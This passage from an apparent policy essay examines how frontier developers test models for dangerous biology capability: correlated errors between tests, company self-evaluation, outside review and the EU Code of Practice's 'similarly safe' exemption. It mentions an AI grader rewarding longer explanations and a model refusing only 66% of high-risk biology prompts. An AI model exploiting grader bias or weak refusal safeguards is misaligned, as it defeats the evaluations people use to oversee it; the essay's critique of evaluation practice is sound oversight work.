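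The second test adds less information if it shares a source of error with the first, and none if the two are identical. Suppose both use some of the same questions, and these happen to suit the new model's style. When the first test wrongly flags an ordinary release, the second also flags it 60% of the time instead of 10%. When the first correctly flags a step change, the second also flags it 90% of the time. Each test is as accurate as before, but they now both flag the same 72 step changes and 54 ordinary releases, so a double alarm is correct only 57% of the time. They also both miss the same 12 step changes, instead of four.

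If the same language model grades two tests and gives longer explanations higher marks, a new model that writes longer explanations will score higher on both. Leaked answers and loosened filters can also affect several tests at once. In Anthropic's portfolio, SecureBio helped to build the virology tasks, the VCT and the screening test, so they may share weaknesses. The RNA task is more independent because another company supplied the data and the answers come from experiments. The human exercises are less independent of one another than they look because most participants used the same early version of the model.

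### Who checks the developers?

The people who choose the tests, interpret the results and write the thresholds mostly work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic says it ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Staff may also consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. One more such model may add little risk, but this rule could let one careless developer lower the standard for everyone.

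Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis because the science is still developing. Fixed limits would also have problems, since an alert threshold set too low would trigger so often that people would ignore it. Developers also know more about their models than anyone else, and they have good reasons to keep some findings secret. OpenAI withheld the details of its novel-threat exercise because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. These are good arguments for confidential outside review, but weak arguments for letting the developer make the final judgement.

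Outside groups already test some models. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. SecureBio measured the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and also found a weakness in its safeguards. According to SecureBio, the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. Such tests are most useful when the reviewers can publish conclusions that the developer dislikes.

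METR's (2026) review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report is a good example of outside review. METR published both its original review and a version that accounted for expected changes, and advised readers to rely on the original. Readers can therefore see what an outsider thought before the company responded. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports, but according to The Next Web it has not done so.

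Voluntary arrangements also depend on which developers take part. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had published by July 2025. Anthropic reported more than ten chemical and biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek reported none for R1.

The European Union has gone further towards a common rule. Developers that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They can skip this if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already found acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different risks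 and know of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

This rule makes the detection of jumps a legal question, and small tests answer it badly. Suppose that two models get exactly the same score on the VCT and disagree on 20% of its 322 questions. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for the new model's true gain is then

$$1.645 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.20}{322}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}$$

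On the 100-question HPCT, the same calculation gives about 7.4 points. A new model could therefore score the same as its predecessor and still be more capable on the pathogens that matter most. A regulator could address this by asking developers to show that the upper limit on any gain is small, which would give them a reason to use longer tests. Currently, a developer with a short, noisy test can find it easier to claim that nothing has changed.

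Laws also have to specify which developers they cover. Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for large companies whose models take more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train. The amount of computing used in training is easy to define, and developers know it before they run any biology test. But Anthropic accepts that the amount needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense. A more efficient training method could produce a sudden gain in biological capability while keeping the model below the threshold.
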